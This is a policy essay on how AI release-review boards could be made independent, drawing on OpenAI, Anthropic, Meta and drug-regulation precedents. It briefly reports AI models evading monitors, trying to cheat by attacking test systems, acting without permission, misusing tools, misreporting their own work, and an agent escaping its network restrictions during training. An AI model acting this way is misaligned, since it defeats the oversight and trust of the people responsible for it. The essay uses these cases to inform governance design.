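OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Each company was supposed to get the board's approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4.

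Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, a spokesman withdrew the denial and said that Bing had run small trials with an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but approved them later. The case is well established because Microsoft admitted bypassing the board. The trials caused no known harm. But outsiders learned of the breach more than a year later, from a former employee's account, and Microsoft faced no consequences for the late approval.

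The board's authority depended on a company recognising that a "small trial" was a deployment and choosing to report it. A release board's charter could close this gap by defining deployment as any use by anyone outside the company and by giving the board its own way to check which models are running.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, described a trust that holds a special class of shares, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees choose their own successors. Theproportion of directors the trust appoints was to grow over time, and by July 2026 its appointees held a majority of the board, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). The trustees have no financial interest in the company.

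Electing directors is a slow way to stop a launch. The trustees would have to learn of the danger, then persuade the board to intervene or replace directors who refused. The new majority would still have to order the executives to stop the launch. Even directors the trust elected owe their duties to the corporation, so the trustees cannot simply instruct them. Under Anthropic's safety policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and told the board and the trust what they had decided.

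Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" but criticise its secrecy. Anthropic has not published the governing agreement, the trustees serve terms of only one year, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to override them. In 2023, Anthropic described the override as a failsafe that would let large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Some override is reasonable in an untested arrangement, because trustees who choose their own successors could also make bad decisions. But it leaves the trust weakest against a broad coalition of investors, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares publicly, which would bring in many more investors. Neither the trustees nor Anthropic has announced that the trust stopped a launch.

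### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta announced its Oversight Board in 2019, after several scandals, to review decisions about what users may post. The board has no say over Meta's AI releases, but it is a useful comparison because its members have more protection than the members of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees, and because it has a public record of rulings.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a separate trust. It put in $130 million at the start and in 2022 promised another $150 million, and it cannot take the money back. Meta appoints the trustees, who formally appoint the board's members. Under the charter, the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision on content. The irrevocable funding protects the board until the money runs out, but Meta could then decline to renew it in response to a very unwelcome ruling.

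Yoshino and Lemos, both board members, count more than 200 decisions by the board. Meta must obey its orders to restore or remove a post. The board has also made over 300 non-binding recommendations on wider policy, and by the board's count Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of them in whole or in part. This is the best compliance record of any company-made board in this section. But a single post has almost no commercial value to Meta, and Meta may refuse the recommendations that could cost it real money. A board with power over frontier launches would be asking a company to give up far more each time.

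| Body | Who appoints and removes members? | Who pays? | What does it see before a launch? | Does its decision bind? | Any launch known to have been stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Presumably the Foundation, which part-owns the company | Managers' briefings on safety evaluations | Yes, according to OpenAI | None |
| Deployment Safety Board | OpenAI and Microsoft | Presumably the two companies | Whatever either company submits | Yes, by agreement between the companies | None; Microsoft bypassed it once |
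| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees choose their successors | Terms unpublished | Under the 2025 policy, the executives' decision | It elects directors but does not rule on launches | None |
| Oversight Board | Trustees whom Meta appoints | A trust that Meta funds | Nothing about AI models | Yes, on individual posts | Outside its remit |

### Two decisions on Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released one model and held back its successor, but did not say publicly what part the committee played in either decision.

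The release was GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a delay of several weeks while staff strengthened the model's safeguards. In tests designed to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Testers also gave both models very hard tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

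However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra controlled its written reasoning better, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A second-stage review should examine whether better behaviour outweighs weaker monitoring. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. Neither post mentions the committee, so a reader cannot tell whether it approved the launch, set conditions or only heard a briefing.

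The refusal came at the end of the month. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that it had dropped the plan after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays the reasons:

- The model sometimes carried on with a project without asking the user's permission.
- It used outside tools when this was unsafe.
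- It gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in other ways but "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had found it hard to combine this persistence with staying within authorised limits.

Press reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company chose not to release the model. Neither Mint nor Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* mentions the committee or names the person who decided. Jain, who explained the decision, is an executive.

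The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can find a fault and that its managers will sometimes accept a delay because of one, even just before the company's developer conference. It tells us little about whether the board can act independently, because nobody has shown that the board and the managers disagreed. OpenAI had its own reasons to wait, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can harm paying customers and the company was already under scrutiny over the Hugging Face breach. It had also added two other models to the GPT-6 line the week before, with more on the way, so the delay may have cost it less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell.

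The committee may still have mattered, because managers who expect a refusal may withdraw a model before anyone votes. In that case, a strong board and an idle one have the same public record. To tell them apart, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company record, for each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. They think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before any formal stop was necessary.

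### What the safety frameworks promise

Most developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a December assessment by SaferAI, compared 12 of these frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and included a quotation and reasoning for each score.

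The 12 companies' overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20 per cent. Scores for independent oversight were lower. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks were also unclear about who made the final decision or held a veto.

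These scores rate written commitments, which may not match what companies do. A company might have a strong safety officer whom its framework never mentions, or its framework might describe an officer whom everybody ignores. Scoring also involved judgement, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks may be natural in such a young field. That excuse is weaker for governance than for risk analysis, because companies can copy an audit committee from a bank but cannot copy a method for measuring the danger of a new AI model. A company that matched its best-scoring competitor on each governance criterion would reach 75 per cent.

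The wording of a large developer's framework now has legal consequences, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million if the developer violates that framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company has promised only to "consider" a pause, it is hard to show that it broke the promise.

### Speed and access against divided loyalty

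Company bodies have advantages over outside reviewers. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. No government department could have held a hearing in that time. Directors can also question engineers about an unreleased model without negotiating access, and a company can recruit people such as Kolter and Christiano who understand the answers. Yoshino and Lemos argue that legislation is necessary but too slow to work alone, though they have some stake in that view as members of a company-funded board.

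This kind of speed matters more during training than at launch. A board has days or weeks to decide on a planned launch, and OpenAI held Astra back for longer than that, which did not appear to ruin the company.

The main objection is that directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, who bear the cost of wrongly stopping a release but little of the harm from wrongly allowing one. Even an honest director can therefore lean towards release.

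OpenAI requires directors to set shareholders' interests aside on safety questions, which addresses much of the risk of capture on paper, but the OpenAI Foundation is itself a very large shareholder. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued its stake of about 26 per cent at $130 billion, so a long delay to a release could shrink its endowment. Directors who sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's must also ignore in one meeting the revenue forecasts they studied in another. OpenAI did not answer a reporter's questions about what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent.

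Enforcement falls mostly to the attorneys general, since investors have little reason to sue over a premature launch. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he cited 80 incidents and accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, made a similar complaint when he resigned. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him saying that the firm's reliance on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". The lawsuit's claims are allegations,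 and Robinson is one witness. Neither account is direct evidence of how the committee behaves, but both bear on the quality of the information it receives.

### Would secure tenure help?

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how information about risks reached OpenAI's board. Under the company's procedures at the time, a Preparedness Team tested models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case on to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from dismissal. If the group decided a danger was not real, it could recommend doing nothing. The directors who were supposed to check the chief executive therefore depended on his appointees for this information.

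Caputo's remedy borrows from American independent agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Fed funds itself from interest on government securities. Caputo would give safety staff similar protection against dismissal, have the board ratify their appointments, and pay for their work from reserved funds that do not depend on the company's growth. Yoshino and Lemos want similar protections for outside boards, including fixed terms, removal only for cause, and funding that the company cannot withdraw.

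Caputo concedes that protected staff would slow decisions and divert money from useful products. American courts have also grown hostile to independent agencies, largely on the grounds that unelected officials should not be able to defy an elected president. That argument has little force inside a company, because its chief executive is not elected by the public. A more practical worry is that secure tenure would make a reviewer who approves everything, or blocks everything, as hard to remove as a brave one, so terms should be fixed and not too long. One-year terms like those of Anthropic's trustees are probably too short, since a trustee who wants to continue soon depends on colleagues for reappointment.

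Tenure would have prevented some of the failures described here, because it makes it harder for an executive to dismiss an awkward adviser. It would not have helped the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft didn't consult. Nor would it have settled the fight at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back within days and most of the directors were gone, because he had the support of staff and investors whom the company needed.

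## Who may ask for a second review, how often and by when

Even a board with secure members can decide only the cases that reach it. The rules on who may bring a case, how many times and by what date change the mix of wrongful releases and wrongful holds, even when every reviewer is honest and equally competent.

In an invented example, 70 of 100 applications to release a model deserve approval and 30 do not. Each review is correct 90 per cent of the time, and reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. The first-stage body then approves 63 models that deserve it and 3 that do not, and wrongly refuses 7.

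### Standing

In Australia's independent review of refused medicine listings and the European re-examination of medicines, only the company can ask for a second review. In the example, all 34 refused applicants would appeal under that rule, 7 with good models and 27 with bad ones. The second-stage board would approve an average of 6.3 good models and 2.7 bad ones. If only objectors could appeal, they would challenge all 66 approvals, and the board would uphold an average of 56.7 good ones and 0.3 bad ones. The table gives the totals when everyone with a right to appeal uses it.

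| Who appeals | Accuracy of the appeal body | Good models released | Bad models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 63 | 3 |
| Refused applicants, once | 90% | 69.3 | 5.7 |
| Refused applicants, up to twice | 90% | 69.93 | 8.13 |
| Objectors, once | 90% | 56.7 | 0.3 |
| Refused applicants, once | 99% | 69.93 | 3.27 |
| Both sides, once | 90% | 63 | 3 |
| Both sides, once | 99% | 69.3 | 0.3 |

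One round of applicant appeals cuts the total number of errors from 10 to 6.4, but that total gives both kinds of error equal weight. Let *B* again be the benefit of a good release and *H* the average harm of a bad one. The appeals add 6.3 good releases and 2.7 bad ones, so they help only if 6.3*B* exceeds 2.7*H*, or *H* is less than about 2.3 times *B*. Objector appeals are the better choice when *H* is above that figure, as it usually will be for a board that exists because a model might cause a catastrophe.

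*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, a 2007 article on drug approval by Carpenter and Ting, reports that earlier studies of agency structure found that parallel reviewers reduce wrongful refusals and increase wrongful approvals, while reviewers in series do the reverse. Applicant appeals work like parallel review because approval from either body is enough, whereas objector appeals work like review in series because a contested model needs approval from both.

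Letting both sides appeal is fair, but it does not by itself make decisions more accurate. If both sides always appealed, the board would decide all 100 cases again and get the same result as the first stage, 63 and 3, for twice the work. Appeals improve accuracy only if the second stage is more accurate than the first or people with justified complaints appeal more often than others.

Allowing an objector to request a second review also requires a suitable objector. Rivals have a motive to delay a launch whatever its merits, and the people a release would harm don't know in advance that they will be harmed. An embedded assessor or a public official with access to the test results would be a better choice, since an objector who can't see the results can't tell the 3 bad approvals from the 63 good ones.

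### Sorting justified appeals from the rest

In the example, appeals by applicants lead to extra bad releases because developers with bad models appeal as readily as those with good ones. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995), an economic analysis of courts, explains when they might not. Losing parties have information about whether the tribunal made a mistake. If those with justified complaints are the ones who appeal, the higher tribunal can correct errors cheaply because it hears only a few cases, and this can be better than spending more on every trial. If only the 7 wrongly refused developers in the example appealed, the totals would be 69.3 good releases and still only 3 bad ones.

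A footnote in Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the condition under which only wronged parties appeal: *R*c > *c* > *R*n. Here *R*c is the expected return from an appeal when the first decision was wrong, *R*n is the expected return when it was right, and *c* is the cost of appealing. A fee can restore the condition when the cost is so low that everyone appeals, and a subsidy can restore it when the cost is too high even for wronged parties.

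In frontier AI, a fee would have to be very large to deter bad applicants. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion to the developer. A good applicant, with a 90 per cent chance of winning, expects $900 million from an appeal, and a bad one, with a 10 per cent chance, expects $100 million. A few million dollars in legal costs will deter neither, so the total cost of appealing must exceed $100 million to deter the bad one. But that would also shut out a small developer with a good model and $100 million at stake, because it expects only $90 million from an appeal. A deposit that applicants forfeit only if they lose would work better. A $112 million deposit would deter bad applicants of both sizes, because they would usually forfeit it, while a wrongly refused small developer would still expect to come out well ahead if it could raise the money.

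These calculations assume that developers know whether their models are safe. A court litigant often knows what happened, but a developer can sincerely believe that a dangerous model is safe, and in that case no fee will deter it from asking for a second review.

Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* raises another objection to the sorting. If only wronged parties appealed, a rational judge would treat the appeal itself as evidence of a mistake and reverse the decision. Parties with weak cases would then appeal too, and the sorting would fail. Shavell replied that judges don't reason this way, and that citing the existence of an appeal as a ground for judgment would seem improper. That is plausible for courts with long traditions, but a new board has none, so its charter would need to say that an appeal is not itself evidence of a mistake.

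The right to appeal can also influence decisions that nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of appeal leads adjudicators to make better initial decisions, at little expense if they adjust those decisions early enough to prevent appeals. If only the applicant can appeal, the same threat favors approval, because first-stage reviewers who dislike being overruled run that risk only when they refuse. The applicant could therefore benefit from the right to appeal even if it never appeals.

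A board with little time can also screen appeals before hearing them. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) presents a model in which an appeal is barred if its chance of success is below a threshold, screened first if the chance is in a middle range, and heard directly if the chance is higher. A short screening stage would save a release board work on hopeless cases. It would also let members quietly drop an awkward objection, unless they had to publish their reasons for refusing to hear it.

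### How many attempts

A second round of applicant appeals adds 0.63 good releases and 2.43 bad ones, because few wrongly refused models remain by then but most of the bad ones are still in the queue. The extra round is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad release is less than about a quarter of the benefit from a good one, which is hard to believe of any frontier model.

If a bad application has a chance *p* of approval at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is

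1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The term in brackets is the chance of refusal at one attempt, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance of refusal at every attempt. With *p* at 10 per cent, the chance of at least one approval is 27 per cent in three attempts and 52 per cent in seven. A company that keeps applying can therefore expect to get a bad model approved eventually, even if the reviewers are honest and right nine times in ten. Unlimited attempts favour the applicants with the most time and money to keep applying.

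The effect is weaker when reviewers share the same errors. Suppose that the standard tests catch a flaw in 10 of the 30 bad models only 70 per cent of the time, and always catch the flaws in the other 20. The first stage still approves 3 bad models on average, but three reviews now release 6.6 instead of 8.13, and no number of reviews can release more than 10. If every reviewer relies on the same test result and repeats the first decision, extra attempts do no harm. But second-stage review is then useless too, because an objector who appeals against a bad approval will lose when the reviewers miss the same flaw again. A second-stage board therefore needs some tests of its own.

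The formula does not apply to a developer that has repaired its model. Suppose that 18 of the 27 correctly refused developers fix the fault and 9 resubmit the same model. The next review would approve, on average, 16.2 repaired models and 0.9 unrepaired ones, which is a good reason to allow re-application. The faults OpenAI cited for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, such as the model's inaccurate accounts of its own work, might not appear in a later version. A sensible rule would limit attempts with an unchanged model and let a company return when it can identify what it has changed in the model or its safeguards. Reviewers would have to check that the company had fixed the danger and had not trained the model to pass the test. If companies learn from each refusal how to pass, *p* rises with every attempt and the formula understates the risk.

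### Applicants who choose when to submit

So far the 70 good and 30 bad applications in the example have been fixed, but companies decide what to submit. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more than the regulator about its product, and the regulator has a higher standard for approving it than the firm would. In each period the firm can submit the product, withdraw it, or pay for an experiment whose result everyone sees. It can run at most two experiments. If the firm submits the product, the regulator approves or refuses it.

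Firms with the best private information and early results tend to submit first. The others withdraw or keep testing in the hope of a better record. The regulator can deter the worst products but can't reliably screen out those just below its standard, so the average approved product is often only just good enough. Easier approval may therefore attract worse applications to a release board. If the prospect of one appeal drew 20 more bad models into the example, 3.8 of them would be approved on average.

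Fees also look less attractive in this model than in Shavell's. When submission is expensive, the regulator takes the firm's willingness to pay as a sign of quality. She approves more readily, which leads to more wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals. A large appeal fee could have the same effect if reviewers assumed that nobody would pay it for a dangerous AI model.

The model also predicts that wrongful approvals will be more common among large firms, which can experiment cheaply, when testing is short, and less common among them when testing is long. Carpenter and Ting checked this against decisions by the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), counting a drug's later withdrawal from at least one highly developed country as a sign of wrongful approval. About 6 per cent of 1,071 drugs were withdrawn in this way. Among experienced firms' drugs with more than ten years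 of clinical development, a one-standard-deviation increase in the firm's experience was associated with a fall of 9 percentage points in the withdrawal rate, as predicted.

The prediction for short testing matters more for AI, where a review may last weeks, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Carpenter and Ting measured error by lines of added safety warnings and found a significant effect in a group of only 18 drugs. The effect disappeared when they widened the group to 34. Their results are a reason to record error rates by company size, but don't show that the largest AI laboratories will receive undeserved approvals.

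### New evidence

An open record favours the applicant. The second-stage board accepts new evidence, and the applicant produces most of the evidence and can read the reasons for refusal before deciding what else to submit. A company might treat the first stage as a rehearsal. A closed record, which allows no new evidence, encourages the company to submit everything at the start. But a closed record is harsh on an applicant if the first-stage body raises a new concern on the last day, and harsher on objectors, who may have had no part in the first stage and so no chance to submit evidence.

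A workable compromise is to send an applicant's new test results to the first-stage body as a re-application, but let the second-stage board hear new evidence of danger at any time, with a right of reply for the applicant. The difference is defensible because the applicant chooses when to run its own tests, whereas evidence of danger, such as a leaked document or an attack on a similar model, can appear without warning.

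Either rule fails if the company can hide unfavourable results. In Carpenter and Ting's model every experiment is public, so a firm that continues after a failure cannot hide it. AI developers, however, run most tests in private. If a bad model passes an unreliable test 10 per cent of the time, it has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent runs (1 − 0.9⁵), and the company could submit only that pass. The record should therefore log every relevant test, including failed and abandoned runs.

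### Fresh review or remand

The totals for appeals assume a fresh review. When only applicants have standing, this favours them, because each refused bad model gets a full second chance. A deferential board would reverse only clear mistakes. If it corrected 60 per cent of wrongful refusals and approved 2 per cent of the bad models that came to it, the totals would be 67.2 good models and 3.54 bad ones approved. That is fewer good models than under a fresh review, but also far fewer bad ones. These percentages are guesses, though a higher standard of proof should move the results in this direction.

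Deference is a problem if the first-stage body is captured. A board that overturns only clear mistakes will uphold doubtful approvals that objectors challenge, and technical uncertainty about frontier models will make many approvals doubtful. The argument for fresh review is therefore stronger for approvals than for refusals.

Remand favours the first-stage body, which keeps the final word and can reach the same result with better reasons. It suits a board that finds a missing test but lacks the staff to run it. However, it delays the applicant's case, and the original reviewers may repeat their mistake. Allowing only one remand, with a specific question and a deadline for the answer, keeps the case from going back and forth indefinitely.

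### What happens to the model during the review

After a refusal, a model normally stays unreleased while the company appeals. The company loses sales in the meantime, so it has a reason to accept conditions it thinks are unjustified. If an objection to an approval automatically suspended the release, a rival could delay it by a month just by sending a letter. But if the release went ahead during the review, the objector might win only after the harm had occurred.

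The rule for access during a second review should depend on whether the company can withdraw the model. If the company runs the model on its own servers, a review of a few weeks limits both the benefit lost by suspending access and the harm done by allowing it. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so a short review does not limit the harm they can do. An objection that passes an initial screening should therefore stop publication of the weights, while a hosted model could remain available to selected users under monitoring. Even a brief, limited release can do damage if an attacker gains access, so the board should be able to suspend the model completely if it gives written reasons.

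### Deadlines in drug review

A short deadline for appeals favours a company with lawyers on its staff, and it can prevent objectors from appealing at all if it starts before they know about the decision. The deadline for objectors should run from the day the board publishes its reasons.

The deadline for the reviewers has more effect on safety, and the best evidence on it comes from drug regulation. In the two decades before 1992, the FDA faced no time limits on its reviews of new drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year made companies pay a fee with each application. In return, the agency promised to hire 600 examiners and, by 1997, to review 90 per cent of standard new drugs within 12 months and 90 per cent of priority drugs within six. Companies had good reason to agree, since the FDA estimated that an extra month on the market could earn them $10 million on average.

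*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, using data on all new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) approved in the United States between 1950 and 2005. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the pre-deadline group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. For a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, the odds were 4.4 times as high, with an interval from 1.2 to 20.5. Both intervals are wide, so the true effects could be small or very large.

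FDA officials disputed the study the same year. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a longer sample and more measures of safety, and again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the safety problems may arise because a looming deadline cuts short the last stage of the work, when officials settle warnings and plans for managing risk. Carpenter and colleagues allow that deadlines may still do more good than harm if patients gain enough from faster access.

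Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reply that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and used data with several clear errors. After correcting both, they found that the link with safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was not neutral, having been among the FDA critics of the 2008 study, but that doesn't make the data errors any less real. Confounding is a serious possibility because a difficult drug takes longer to assess, so it is more likely to reach the deadline undecided, and it might also turn out more dangerous even if nobody rushed.

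Later work avoids part of this problem by looking at dates that have no official force. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. There is no obvious reason why difficult drugs should be ready for approval just before a holiday, so rushing is a more plausible explanation. The finding is still a correlation and concerns informal targets, so it doesn't settle the argument about the FDA's legal deadlines. There is better evidence that decisions bunch before deadlines than that bunching makes drugs less safe.

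### Thirty days for a frontier model

Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days of voluntary early access. De Mooy points out that the rollout of GPT-5.6 left undefined when that period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it ends. A company and an agency could therefore each interpret the limit in their own favour. A 30-day AI review would also be far shorter than the ten months the FDA has had for most new drugs since 1997, and its reviewers would have less settled methods.

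Suppose that reviewers finish 80 of the 100 applications in time and that the other 20 contain the same mix of good and bad models. Default release lets those 20 out unreviewed, for a total of 64.4 good models and 8.4 bad ones, slightly more bad ones than after two rounds of applicant appeals. Default delay releases 50.4 good and 2.4 bad models by day 30 and holds 14 good ones that nobody has found fault with. The unfinished cases are probably harder than average, so default release may be worse than these totals suggest.

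Under either default, one side can also gain by stalling. Under default release, an applicant gains by delivering documents late, or in quantities that no panel can read in a month. The reviewers can prevent automatic release only by refusing, so an unsure reviewer on day 29 may turn down a model that needed another week of tests. Default delay lets an agency block a launch by doing nothing, without giving a reason that anyone could challenge, and politicians could use this to punish a company.

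De Mooy, who prefers default release, also suggests a public log of extensions and a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress when the reviewers fail to report. Her proposal works well when officials don't respond, but less well when a reviewer runs out of time on a dangerous model. If the FDA misses one of the review deadlines it has had since 1992, it may face criticism and budget trouble, but the drug stays off the market. Studies of those deadlines therefore provide little evidence of how people behave when a missed deadline means release.

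The default could depend on the kind of release, as it does in the interim rule. The clock would start when the reviewers confirmed that they had the access they needed, and it would pause while the applicant owed them material. The reviewers could extend the deadline once if they published their reasons. If the deadline passed without a decision, the developer could release a hosted model to selected users, but would still need a decision to launch it more widely or publish its weights. The developer could also treat the lack of a decision as a refusal and appeal immediately, so the reviewers would gain no advantage by doing nothing.

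Approvals made late in a review deserve a further check. Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief based on the work of Cohen and colleagues, suggests a "holding tank" in which regulators re-examine some drugs approved in busy periods before giving final clearance. It also suggests spreading approvals more evenly over the year, but a release board with only a handful of cases could do little of that. A holding tank would be easier to run. The second-stage board could spend a few days re-checking any approval made in the last 48 hours of a review, starting with the conditions and safeguards that the first reviewers had the least time to check.

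## Australia's independent review of refused medicine listings

Since 2005, a drug company that fails to win a public subsidy in Australia has been able to ask for an independent review or apply again. Unlike AI release decisions, subsidy decisions concern value for money more than danger.

### How a medicine gets a subsidy

The Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme (PBS) began in 1948, with free medicines for pensioners and 139 essential drugs for everyone else. Lopert (2009), in *Evidence-Based Decision-Making Within Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme*, estimates that it had come to subsidise about 80 per cent of prescriptions filled by Australian pharmacists. Lopert, a government medical adviser, had earlier defended the independent review in Parliament, so hers is an insider's account.

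Once the national drug regulator has approved a medicine as safe, effective and well made, the company can sell it to anyone who will pay the full price. To get a subsidy, the company must apply to the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC), which has up to 18 members, including doctors, a pharmacist, a health economist and a consumer representative. The committee compares the medicine with the treatment it would probably replace and judges whether the extra benefit is worth the extra cost. It usually measures this as the cost of each additional quality-adjusted life year (QALY), meaning a year of life in full health. PBAC has no fixed limit, but its chair has described anything above A$50,000 per QALY as "on the high side".

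The company chooses and presents the evidence, and academic groups contracted by the health department check it. The company can reply in writing to the groups' commentary and then to the advice of two subcommittees before PBAC decides at the end of a 17-week cycle.

Under the National Health Act 1953, the health minister can add a medicine to the scheme only if PBAC has recommended it. PBAC therefore holds a veto, and a company it has refused gains nothing by asking the minister to overrule it. The minister may turn down a recommended medicine but rarely does, and expensive listings also need Cabinet approval. However, the minister appoints the committee's members, who according to Lopert serve "at the Minister's pleasure".

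### The fight over membership in 2001

On 31 December 2000, the government dissolved PBAC and its subcommittees under a new law. Henry and Birkett (2001) complain in *Changes to the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee* that the Senate passed the law with surprising haste. David Henry had chaired the economics subcommittee, and Donald Birkett had chaired PBAC.

The law let outside bodies nominate a wider range of people and limited members' terms. Moynihan notes in *Update to the Australian Case Study* that a government review had already proposed these changes and that they were not controversial in themselves. They raised suspicion because they were made quickly and without a transition. The new limits also counted years members had already served.

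The government then left Henry out of the new committee structure and gave a PBAC seat to Pat Clear, whom the Australian Medical Association (AMA) called an industry lobbyist. *PBAC's Independence Must Be Protected* (AMA) sets out the doctors' objection and warns that other members might resign. Three members, including Birkett, did resign, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan outlet. It also quotes Henry as telling a Melbourne newspaper that he had been "an impediment to the industry's interests". In an interview with Rees (2001) for the same website, he said the government was responding to persistent complaints from drug companies. The introduction to that interview wrongly names Clear as head of the committee; Australian Parliament records show that Lloyd Sansom, a professor of pharmacy, became chair in 2001.

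Michael Wooldridge, the health minister, denied that Clear had a conflict of interest. The government also denied weakening PBAC, but Moynihan reports that it defended the changes partly by saying the old committee had been too critical of the industry. This could be an honest complaint, because a committee that refuses good medicines harms patients. It also confirms part of Henry's account, that the government replaced the members partly because of their attitude to drug companies.

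The critics could point to who left the committee and who joined, but not to a medicine that the new committee recommended and the old one would have refused.

Industry later gained a recognised way to propose a member. BiotechDispatch's *Industry nomination appointed to PBAC* reports that a later minister, Greg Hunt, appointed Michelle Burke, a former Bristol-Myers Squibb executive, from a list of industry nominees. The minister could have declined to appoint anyone, and the government accepted a name only on the industry bodies' third attempt.

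### A right of review by treaty

Australia signed a free trade agreement with the United States in May 2004. Its annex on medicines requires each country to offer an independent review if an applicant directly affected by a decision requests one. In an accompanying exchange of letters, Australia promised a review of PBAC decisions "where an application has not resulted in a PBAC recommendation to list". The trade deal is therefore the reason only refused applicants can use the review. A patient group that thinks a medicine is unsafe, or an economist who thinks the price is too high, cannot use it to challenge a positive recommendation.

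The Australian Parliament's *Annex on Pharmaceuticals* summarises the evidence a parliamentary committee heard on the deal that April and May. Ken Harvey, a doctor and one of the deal's most active critics, thought companies would inevitably use their lawyers, money and public relations to make PBAC soften its decisions. He expected weaker economic tests, or subsidies for wider uses than the evidence supported. The Australia Institute, a think tank, predicted that prices would rise at once and grow faster later. The academics Tom Faunce and Peter Drahos objected to the principles in the deal's annex, which emphasised innovation and competitive markets without clearly protecting a country's right to put public health first.

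Lopert, speaking for the health department, replied that companies already lobbied hard after a refusal and that the review would move this lobbying into a formal channel. The reviewer would have no power to recommend a higher price. Medicines Australia, the industry association, made a similar point about prices. It called the review a safeguard for patients and argued that companies that invest heavily in a medicine deserve a fair procedure.

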